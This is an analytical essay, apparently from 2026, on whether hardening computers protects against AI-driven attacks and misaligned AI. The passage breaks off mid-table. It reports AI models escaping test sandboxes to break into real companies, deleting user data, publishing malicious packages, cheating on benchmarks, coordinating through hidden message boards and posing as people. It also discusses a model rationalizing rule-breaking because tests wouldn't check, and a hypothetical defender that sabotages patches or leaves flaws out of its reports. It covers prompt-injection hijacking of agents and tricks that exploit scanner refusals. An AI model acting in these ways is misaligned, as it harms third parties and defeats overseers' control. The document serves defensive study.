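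GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and some newer models are much harder to mislead. *LogJack* (2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs to fix faults. Attackers' text in the logs hijacked Llama 3.3 70B in 86.2 percent of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 160. Opus is the larger of the two Claude models, so greater ability did not guarantee greater resistance. Sonnet's result is still compatible with a true hijacking rate of up to 2.3 percent. At a rate of 2 percent, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

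Criminals and spies already try to evade AI security tools. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine in 2026. The script included a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The comment did nothing when the script ran, and ESET thinks it was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read further. The trick would work on a scanner that counts a refusal as a clean result, but not on one that sends refused files to a person.

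*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examined 84 malicious samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text aimed at AI analysts. The best techniques swayed the result in the attacker's favor in about 35 percent of test runs. At least four attackers had copied one such comment word for word, which suggests that the method is spreading because it takes almost no effort. Defenders can search for the text, however, because the model has to be able to read it.

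### A defender with too many permissions

The hospital bought its agent to shrink its attack surface, but letting the agent read every log, close alerts, disable accounts and disconnect machines would also add to that surface. Without the agent, a malicious request to the hospital's website could do damage only if the website had a flaw. The agent would also read the request in the logs, which might cause it to close the alert about the attack or lock doctors out of their accounts. The agent would also hold the credentials for all these actions, so an intruder who took over its server would get them too.

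Unlike a buffer overflow, prompt injection has no complete fix, because current language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. Operators can still limit what a compromised agent can do.

The simplest limit is to withhold permissions. The university's agent for investigating alerts, for example, could only look up records. The hospital could go a little further and let its agent isolate office laptops, while leaving accounts and medical equipment to people. Pandey and Bhujang recommend letting a model advise inaction only if it cites explicit evidence that a program can check.

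Another safeguard is an ordinary program that checks the agent's actions. In *LogJack*, scanning the logs for hidden instructions failed because normal log formatting disguised them. Checking the commands the agents tried to run was partly effective, since dangerous commands have recognizable patterns. A stricter program could permit only a short list of commands and stop the agent from disconnecting more than five machines an hour. An attacker cannot use hidden instructions to change such a program's rules, though the hourly limit would also slow the response to a genuine outbreak.

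Diversity helps when the defenses fail in different ways. If three malware detectors each missed 16 percent of altered files, and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same file only 0.4 percent of the time. Real misses overlap. In the VirusTotal results, changes aimed at one detector also fooled others. Similarly, three agents built on the same language model would add little protection, since one sentence could mislead them all. Extra detectors also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless files and any one can raise an alarm, the combined rate may be as high as 0.3 percent.

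Operators also have to keep testing these defenses as attacks change. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems (NIST, 2026). In November, the agency published a draft catalog, focused on agents, of attacks on machine learning.

### Hijacking a trustworthy system

Whether better software security would prevent the hijackings that the 2022 agenda warned about depends on how the attacker gets control.

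Some hijackings would start with an ordinary software flaw. Lahav and Nevo mention a critical flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building on its language models, that let outsiders run their own code on the server where the weights were stored. They consider machine learning software even less secure than software in general. Tools that find and patch flaws are directly useful against such hijackings.

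Prompt injection can succeed even when the operating system, the network and the agent's surrounding program all work as their programmers intended, because the model follows an attacker's instructions. A fully patched hospital would therefore be as exposed to it as a badly maintained one.

An attacker could also alter the weights or the training data. To detect altered weights, a developer can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file and check the copy on each server against it before loading the model. The fingerprint would still match if the approved model had already learned bad behavior from poisoned data, so the developer also needs to control where the data comes from.

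### Stealing model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why thieves would want the file containing a model's weights. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Someone who stole a comparable model's weights would need only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Lahav and Nevo, who worked on the study, say the thief could also remove many of the developer's safeguards fairly easily.

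The study lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security, with 167 recommended measures in all. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant for criminal groups and disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a company that a leading state has made a priority target. Many of the 38 methods work even if the developer's software has no mistakes. An attacker can bribe staff, plant a $180 USB cable that takes over any computer it is plugged into, or pick up the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off.

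Two unusual features of model weights can help developers protect them from theft. People use the weights constantly but seldom need to read the whole file, so a company can keep them behind an interface that returns only the model's answers. The weights are also very large, so limiting a server's outgoing traffic slows theft. At 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte would take about nine days, which would give defenders time to notice. A compressed copy would take less time, and the limit doesn't protect copies on researchers' laptops, where some laboratories have kept weights.

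Customers can imitate a model without breaking in, by training another model on its answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. The only defenses are to limit customers' use and monitor it for suspicious patterns.

Protecting weights is also less useful if rivals learn how to make their own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the methods that make AI systems more efficient. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a training run that used $100 million of computing would need $12.5 million two years later, for anyone who knew the new methods.

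An employee can give away such a method in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways for methods to leak, and the experts they consulted thought that even unsophisticated attackers could exploit human weaknesses. The main defense is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two highest levels, a company might need shielded buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. These measures would slow its research and might require the government's help.

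Nevo's proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, covers hardware, personnel and buildings as well as software, along with work that supports all of these. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn Security Level 5, the highest level, into detailed requirements for data centers.

### What general hardening covers

| Threat to an AI system | Effect of patching common software | What the developer or operator has to add |
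|---|---|---|
| An intruder exploits a flaw in the server | Prevents it if the patch arrives first | Prompt patching of specialized AI software too |
| An intruder uses a stolen password or a bribed employee | May limit how far the intruder gets | Vetting, and a second person's approval to copy weights |
| Hidden instructions mislead an agent | Almost none | Narrow permissions and fixed checks on actions |
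| Someone alters the weights or training data | Helps if the attacker has to break in | Fingerprints of weights and control of data sources |
| A customer imitates the model | None | Monitoring and limits on use |
| An employee reveals training methods | None | Dividing knowledge among staff |
| A state targets the company | Removes some ways in | Isolated and shielded facilities |

General hardening still matters for several rows where it is not enough on its own. The program that caps outgoing traffic and the interface that protects the weights both run on ordinary operating systems, and an intruder who controls the operating system can switch them off. But few people have worked on the last column. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. The same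 rough method, listing organizations and guessing how many people each had on relevant projects, gave an estimate of 150 to 200 people working on the security of critical infrastructure.

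## Measuring defensive ability apart from offensive ability

A hospital choosing a model for its security agent needs to know how well the model defends. Anyone who supports cyberdefense as a way to reduce risk from AI also needs to know whether the model helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Most published scores don't show either, because they measure skills that both sides use.

### Shared and one-sided skills

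Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws and prove they are real. The overlong message that crashes the OPEN program shows the maintainer that the flaw is real and gives an attacker the first half of an exploit. It helps the maintainer somewhat more, because a maintainer can fix a flaw without knowing whether anyone could exploit it. An attacker can't use the flaw if the target never runs the faulty code or if outside input never reaches it, according to *FrontierCyber*, which describes a test from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models.

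If attackers and defenders can buy the same skill, the outcome may depend on who spends more. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must spend more on finding exploits in their own systems than attackers will spend on using them. But equal spending may not benefit both sides equally. The users of a shared library can split the cost of searching it for exploits, but an attacker who finds one can use it against all of them.

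Other skills mostly serve one side.

| Skill | Mainly serves | What the other side can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing correct patches | Defenders | Learn about the flaw from the published patch |
| Triage of reports and alerts | Defenders | Pick the most rewarding flaws to exploit |
| Detecting intruders | Defenders | Practice against a copy of the detector |
| Recovery, such as removing an intruder and restoring files | Defenders | Very little |
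| Exploiting flaws reliably | Attackers | Check how serious a flaw is |
| Staying hidden | Attackers | Test whether a detector works |
| Moving from one machine to the next | Attackers | Find weak links inside a network |

CyberStrike, a test from the company Turing (2026), divides its 200 tasks along similar lines: 120 in defensive engineering, 68 in attack and 12 in incident investigation. A patch passes only if it is secure and legitimate users can still do their work. Twelve investigations are too few for a precise score. A model that solved six of them might have a true success rate from about 25 to 75 percent.

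### Three tasks on the same software

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tests how well agents detect, exploit and patch flaws in the same 25 real systems. It uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. One flaw, in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a user delete someone else's project because the code did not check for permission.

| Task | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Best score |
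|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The code, the running system and any logins it needs | An exploit that works now but fails after the researchers fix one of the known flaws | 12.5% |
| Exploit | The same, plus a description of one flaw and a goal, such as deleting a particular project | The exploit reaches the goal, but fails on the patched version | 67.5% |
| Patch | The same, plus a description of one flaw | The researchers' exploit stops working and the software still passes its tests | 90% |

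Detecting new flaws, the skill that offense and defense share, was by far the hardest. The test also underestimates this skill, since an agent usually gets no credit for finding a flaw the researchers didn't know about. The patching score is probably too high, because it relies on one exploit per flaw and on human-written tests, and experts have rejected many patches that passed similar checks.

Three of the eight agents patched far more flaws than they exploited, and the researchers describe these three as stronger at defense. But the same model can look like a better defender or a better attacker depending on the software around it.

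| Model | Agent | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extra reasoning | The researchers' own agent | 67.5% | 60% |
| OpenAI o3 | Codex | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI o3 | The researchers' own agent | 37.5% | 35% |

The coding products Claude Code and Codex have tools for reading and editing files, which help with patches but may not help with exploits. Codex with o3 also refused about 14 percent of the time on safety grounds, which may have lowered its exploit score. An attacker would pick whichever setup attacks best, so an estimate of offensive ability should use the highest exploit score, not the exploit score of the product that patches best. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

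### Attack tests fill up faster

ExploitBench measures only offensive skill. A model tries to build working exploits in a controlled environment, and its score is the share of attack goals it achieves. According to Mosk, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation scored Claude Mythos Preview at 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 40.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100 percent on the public version (Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). The model before it had scored 78.5 percent, according to Goryachev (2026). The government and OpenAI may have run the test under different conditions, but once a model scores 100 percent, the test can't distinguish it from a better one.

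The British government's AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of its expert capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since come close to 100 percent on some of the institute's tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

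Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real systems without a known solution, is still hard enough to measure further progress. GPT-6 Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the elite ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

Systems have more room to improve on defensive tests, partly because researchers have made the tests stricter. A patching test is easy to pass if it gives a lot of help and checks little. Xu and colleagues' test of Java flaws gave each system a working proof of the flaw, the project's tests and the change that introduced it. AutoPatchBench covers only C and C++ flaws that fuzzers found, and mainly checks whether the crash goes away. On Shen and colleagues' stricter PatchBench, even the best setup failed about four in ten tasks.

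A single percentage isn't enough to measure detection, because an agent that called everything an attack would miss none. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) reports that extended reasoning helped models less on two security tests than it does in mathematics or coding. The tests were CyberSOCEval, which covers work in security operations centers, and a similar test of knowledge about attackers.

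Attack skills are easier to score than defensive skills. A program can check whether a model retrieved the hidden text, but it may take an expert to see that a patch hides a crash without fixing the bug. The value of a detector also depends on how rare attacks are.

### How both scores can rise while defenders lose

Suppose researchers publish 100 flaws in a hospital's software. A model writes correct patches for a share *p* of them, operators install a share *i* of those patches in time, and attackers with the same model can exploit a share *e* of whatever remains open. The number of flaws that attackers can use is

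**100 × (1 − p × i) × e**

| | Old model | New model | New model with perfect patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws it patches correctly | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Flaws it can exploit | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Usable flaws if operators install every patch in time | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Usable flaws if they install half in time | 14 | 36 | 30 |

The new model leaves the hospital worse off, even though it is better at both tasks and still scores higher on patching than on exploitation, which makes it look like a tool for defenders. Even if the hospital installs patches promptly, the number of open flaws only halves while the exploitation score triples. If it installs them slowly, even a perfect patching score would leave it with more than twice as many usable flaws as before.

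The outcome also depends on who has the model. If defenders had the new model while attackers still used the old one, the number of usable flaws would fall from 8 to 4, or from 14 to 12 with slow installation, but neither benchmark score would change.

The example assumes that hard-to-patch flaws are no easier or harder to exploit than others. It also leaves out detection, which could stop an attacker who has a working exploit.

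### Simulated networks without a security team

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones, a range from the AI Security Institute, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

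A month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). This improvement alone could be luck, because with only ten attempts, the true success rate behind the original result could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done that before.

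Neither range had defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore don't show whether a model can stay hidden, keep its access after someone notices, or finish before a security team shuts it out. If a team had a 5 percent chance of catching and stopping the intruder at each step, a model that never made a mistake would still complete all 32 steps only 19 percent of the time (0.95³²). If that chance were 1 percent, the model would succeed 72 percent of the time. The results don't show which figure is more realistic, and a model might choose quieter steps if it detected that it was being monitored.

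RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests. The AI Security Institute also planned to add them, and on December 1 it published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research (AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). The institute spent five months building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps, and it did not deliberately add a way in.

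GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

Zero Energy measures how well a carefully built network resists intrusion without help from people. Each machine had automatic protection, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to the intrusion (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Automatic protection may be a weak substitute for a security team, since *BypassGym* (Yuan and Dong, 2026) found that even small models could often get a program past commercial products of this kind.

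Other conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's main password protections, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services from the start. They had no passwords, but in effect they began with a foothold inside the network. The next version will separately test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

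The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. Access would make these tests more informative but also more dangerous to run. The institute had tightened its rules after an incident, reported in August, in which agents in a test used the internet to act against real people, far outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests until it had added live monitoring and stricter controls (AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

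### The same model on both sides

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran attacks on the same networks with and without an AI defender. In the main comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6 was both the attacker and the defender. The defender could change passwords and settings, watch for intruders and respond during the attack.

| Network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Two test networks, with 6 and 30 machines | The attacker captured every target | The attacker captured none, against the best defensive setup |
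| Military intelligence exercise | The attacker took over all 16 machines | The attacker took over none |
| Company network | The attacker took over most machines | The attacker took over 45% fewer and advanced a third as fast |

The study also gives the clearest evidence that defensive ability can exist without much offensive ability. A smaller model, alias2-mini, captured no targets when it attacked the test networks, but it defended them as well as Opus 4.6 did. On the company network, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, so an outside group should repeat the comparison.

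The researchers compared an AI defender with no defender, but most organizations would want a comparison with their own staff. They also counted only captured targets and machines, so a defender could get a perfect score by switching off services that employees need. The scoring of the Cyber Grand Challenge penalized such shutdowns.

Results from one network may not carry over to another. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 20 trials, gave the defender a 30-minute head start. The attacker won all ten trials on a company network and none of the ten on a military one, regardless of which model defended. In eight of its ten wins, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing machines and used it to control those machines.

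The military result may partly reflect the time limit. An unopposed attacker had needed about 48 hours of combined work to take over such a network, and each trial gave the attacker about five and a half hours. The researchers reply that the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans well before the end. A longer trial, or one with a stronger attacker, could settle this.

A fuller experiment would run four versions on each of many networks, giving the AI model to only the attackers, only the human security team, both, or neither. If attackers succeed in 20 percent of attempts when neither side has the model and in 30 percent when both do, the model has made defenders worse off, even if giving it to the defenders alone would have cut the rate to 10 percent.

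### Trials with people and results in the field

Bono's trial with 167 analysts shows how to measure how much AI helps defenders on one task. Researchers could do the same for whole intrusions by giving an AI model to some security teams, chosen at random, and running the same attacks against every team. They would record how many attacks each team stopped, how long recovery took and how much ordinary work the response interrupted.

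*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) measured defensive ability on a small scale. It tested automated defenders against a live automated attacker, then gave the same task to five people with experience in reading logs. The people could use only one dashboard and a simple form for choosing responses, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a real security team would perform. A trial would also need many more participants. If attackers normally succeed 40 percent of the time, it would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 20 percent.

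Field results avoid the artificial setting but are harder to interpret. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several leading models to look for mistakes in a copy of its research platform. They found and fixed several, including a setting that let an attacker impersonate other users. This improved security, but nobody knows what the same staff would have found in two weeks without the models. Irregular adds that such discoveries depend on timing, tools and luck, and that researchers can't reuse a flaw as a fair test once it is public.

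Mosk's comparison of companies with and without Mythos Preview comes closer to measuring defense, because it tracks what attackers did. Most of the fall in the share of flaws that attackers exploited came from flaws they were already using on the day of publication. The share already in use on that day fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese companies. But Anthropic chose which companies got the model, and they may have differed from the others in ways that aren't in the records.

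A developer could remove this problem by randomly choosing which suitable organizations get early access, then comparing break-ins between those with and without it over the following months. If 10 percent of organizations would normally suffer a serious break-in during that period, the trial would need about 430 organizations in each group to reliably detect a fall to 5 percent. For comparison, Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing in June added about 150 organizations.

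## Whether hardened computers would constrain a misaligned AI

Hardened computers would constrain a misaligned AI only when it had to break into them. How often that happened would depend on what the AI needed and what people had already given it.

### What it would need

Hendrycks and a co-author argue in a 2022 post that a strategic AI has a reason to seek power whatever its goals, since "power helps agents more easily achieve their goals". That power could take at least four forms on computers the AI doesn't own.

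| What it needs | By breaking in | Without breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Take over other people's servers | Use the machines its operators assigned to it, or rent more |
| Copies of itself | Take its weights from the developer's computers | Persuade an employee to copy them, or start as a model that anyone can download |
| Money | Steal from accounts | Earn it, trick people into paying, or spend from accounts that users connected |
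| Control of infrastructure | Break into the systems that run a power grid or hospital | Use control that operators gave it, or persuade their staff |

Computing power is probably the easiest of these to get without a break-in. Cloud companies rent servers to anyone who can pay, and a human accomplice could open the account if the company asks for identification. A very large order would attract attention, though, so an AI that wanted a whole data center might have to steal the capacity or keep using the machines it already had.

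Hardening matters more for stopping an AI from copying itself. If an AI's weights exist only on its developer's servers, the measures that keep out human thieves also make it harder for the AI to copy the weights elsewhere. But a misaligned AI could influence other systems without moving its weights. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's warning about personal agents that read and send messages for their users. Email, chat and shared documents connect these agents, which in Green's view supplies "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine, and this kind could spread as text through agents that have permission to read it and pass it on.

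Banks can make theft harder by patching their software, but patches don't prevent fraud or stop an AI from earning money. How much control an AI has over infrastructure depends heavily on the access operators give it. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), by May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

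Suppose an AI has a 40 percent chance of getting what it needs by breaking into computers and, independently, a 30 percent chance of getting it some other way. Its overall chance of success is then 58 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). Flawless software would lower this only to 30 percent, and the AI might respond by putting more effort into the other ways.

### The break-ins during tests in 2026

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests in 2026. OpenAI disclosed the first case on July 21. Several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a benchmark and had used an internal message board to help one another.

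The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases, also in tests run by Irregular.

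| Model | How it reached the internet | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Exploited a zero-day in the test environment | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Configuration mistake | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Configuration mistake | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
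| An internal Anthropic research model | Configuration mistake | Broke into an unrelated company's system, recognized that the company was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Configuration mistake | Broke into an outside system after its target failed and it could not end the exercise |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Configuration mistake | Exploited a flaw in another company's system |
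| Google's Gemini | Configuration mistake | Entered three companies' systems with guessed or publicly exposed credentials, then stopped |

Ordinary good practice would probably have stopped every case that began with a configuration mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic says it believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Checking the connections before the tests began would have been enough to ensure that isolation.

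The victims could also have stopped several of the attacks. In the first three incidents, Claude exploited basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords and services that required no password, rather than complex flaws. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes similar weaknesses in the Gemini cases.

The Mythos 5 incident began differently, because anyone may publish a package in the library Mythos 5 used. The library's defenses removed its package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had installed it by then. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages for malicious code. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, so a better-isolated scanner would have prevented the break-in that followed. Mythos 5 had also looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. It found none, which delayed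 it, but it then opened the account with a free service.

OpenAI's case is harder to blame on poor practice. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that, unlike in the other companies' cases, OpenAI's agent found its own way out through a previously unknown flaw. Nobody could have installed a patch for it. But a faster response might have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent that break-in, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

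There is disagreement about how far these models were misaligned. Google does not consider the Gemini incidents misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure, but it changed its mind after a longer investigation. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified only about 1 percent of it as real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward finishing the task.

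The incidents do not resemble an AI planning to take power, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide. The models had instructions to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how often simple precautions are missing, but weaker evidence of how well those precautions would hold against an AI deliberately working around them.

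### Why hardening could help

Ross McKerchar of Sophos argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that long-established security fundamentals "still decide the outcome". Sophos sells security products, but Anthropic's finding about basic weaknesses supports the claim for models like these. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signers of an open letter also argued for hardening computers promptly. They wrote that "we can use the defenders' window to make our digital world much more secure", according to Insurance Journal. Both arguments concern attacks in general, but Hendrycks and Mazeika had already made a similar one about very powerful AI adversaries.

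Delaying a break-in is useful because it gives staff more time to notice it. Suppose staff have a 5 percent chance each day of spotting an intruder. An AI that needs two days to break in would go unnoticed about 90 percent of the time (0.95²). If hardening stretched the break-in to 30 days, the AI would go unnoticed only about 21 percent of the time (0.95³⁰).

The earliest of the three 2026 break-ins that Anthropic first reported happened in April, and Anthropic contacted the victims in late July. The two organizations it could reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Delay would have helped them little unless they had also improved their monitoring.

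Hardening also helps when a model's own restraint is unreliable. The internal research model stopped after recognizing a real company, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model many times from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. Newer models do better but are still not dependable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks these rates are higher than a fixed test would produce, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behavior.

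How much protection each removed flaw adds depends on the intruder's skill. If *n* flaws remain and the intruder finds each with probability *s*, the chance of finding at least one is

**1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

| Flaws left | Intruder who finds each flaw 0.5% of the time | Intruder who finds each flaw 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | Practically 100% |
| 10 | 5% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

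Removing 90 of 100 flaws in a computer system would greatly hinder a weaker intruder but barely hinder a stronger one. Hardening therefore matters most against AI systems that are not far above human ability. Such systems might also come first, and slowing them down could then give people time to detect and correct the misalignment before more capable systems exist.

### Why it could fail

The main reason for doubt, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is that a far more capable AI may find flaws that every human and every earlier model missed, and one may be enough. Trail of Bits, the company that came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, tried to contain an OpenAI model in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that engineers use to keep a program away from the real one. It concluded that a standard VM can't hold an agent with strong hacking skills because the VM has too much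 attack surface. Schneier (2026) endorses the test in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

A specially built machine with fewer features might be more secure because it has fewer places for a flaw. Several layers of defense can also help. An intruder with a 50 percent chance of breaching each of three layers would breach all three 12.5 percent of the time if the layers failed independently. But layers often share a processor, an operating system or an administrator, which can make them fail together.

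The AI may also have a choice of targets. If 1,000 organizations each have a 99 percent chance of resisting it, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 0.004 percent, so an AI that needs just one foothold will almost certainly get it. But it would take over computers at only about 10 organizations, compared with about 100 if each had a 90 percent chance of resisting. General hardening can thus limit how much an AI gains even when it can't keep the AI out. If the AI needs one particular thing, such as its own weights, defenders can concentrate on protecting that.

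An AI can also get around secure software by deceiving people. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes agents in a UK AI Security Institute test that created fake human identities to try to manipulate people. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in the same test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this test deliberately gave the model internet access, unlike the companies' tests, so it was not meant to keep the model isolated. Moody also reports that OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and posed as its administrator. A software patch would not have prevented either deception, but stricter identity checks might have.

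Some of the people most worried about future systems still want better containment. A letter published in August by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warns that gaps in testing could let a more capable model compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems, and asks for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Anthropic also supports stronger isolation but writes that "secure infrastructure will always be only one of several necessary layers of defense".

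These views conflict less than they appear to. McKerchar writes about intrusions that have already happened, and basic precautions would have stopped most of them. The doubts about hardening mainly concern AI systems that routinely find new flaws or don't need them. OpenAI's case suggests that the first kind of system is no longer hypothetical, at least for test environments.

### When the defending AI is misaligned

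AI models now find and patch software flaws on a scale that people can't match. If one of those models shared the aims of a misaligned intruder, or was itself the intruder, automating more of the defense could make computers less safe.

A misaligned model could leave a flaw in a patch, for example by setting the new length limit in the OPEN program one byte too high. A reviewer who caught the error could not tell whether it was sabotage, because honest models often write faulty patches too. It would be even harder to detect a model that left flaws out of its report. If it found 100 flaws and reported 99, the software's maintainers would see an excellent result, and if the last flaw surfaced later, they would take it for an ordinary miss.

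The case for giving defenders a head start also changes when a misaligned AI searches for flaws on their behalf, because the AI is itself the attacker. It knows about every flaw it finds, and fast patching helps only if it reports the flaw.

So far there is more evidence of models taking shortcuts than of models committing sabotage. Late in Mythos 5's training, an automated classifier flagged 2 percent of its practice tasks as cases where the model had rationalized breaking a rule it knew. The most common rationalization, found in 42 percent of the flagged tasks, was that the tests wouldn't check. A model with this habit is a poor choice for writing patches that are judged by tests, even if it would never try to break into anything. Some of the faulty patches in earlier studies were also shortcuts that hid a crash without fixing its cause.

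Buyers can't easily tell which models have such habits. Anthropic's own testing before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company had trained another version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, but it released the version trained without them because employees found that one more usable. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less aligned. An ordinary product decision could therefore produce an untrustworthy defender, without anyone tampering with the model.

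Having a second company's model review each patch would catch some of these problems. But models trained on similar data may miss the same flaws, and a reviewer can't inspect a report that the first model never wrote. Human review works best for short patches to code that somebody knows well, and there are already too few people to do it.

### What a proof of security can guarantee

Formal verification lets people use a patch without trusting whoever wrote it. An AI can write both the code and a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. A separate program, small enough for people to examine closely, then checks every step of the proof and rejects it if it is wrong, whatever the AI intended.

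Such a guarantee also doesn't weaken as attackers become more capable. If a correct proof shows that the OPEN program never writes outside its buffer, no message can make it do so, however intelligent the sender. In terms of the earlier table, the number of flaws of that kind in that code is zero.

But gaps in the specification or the assumptions would still leave an AI several openings.

| What someone has proved | What could still go wrong |
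|---|---|
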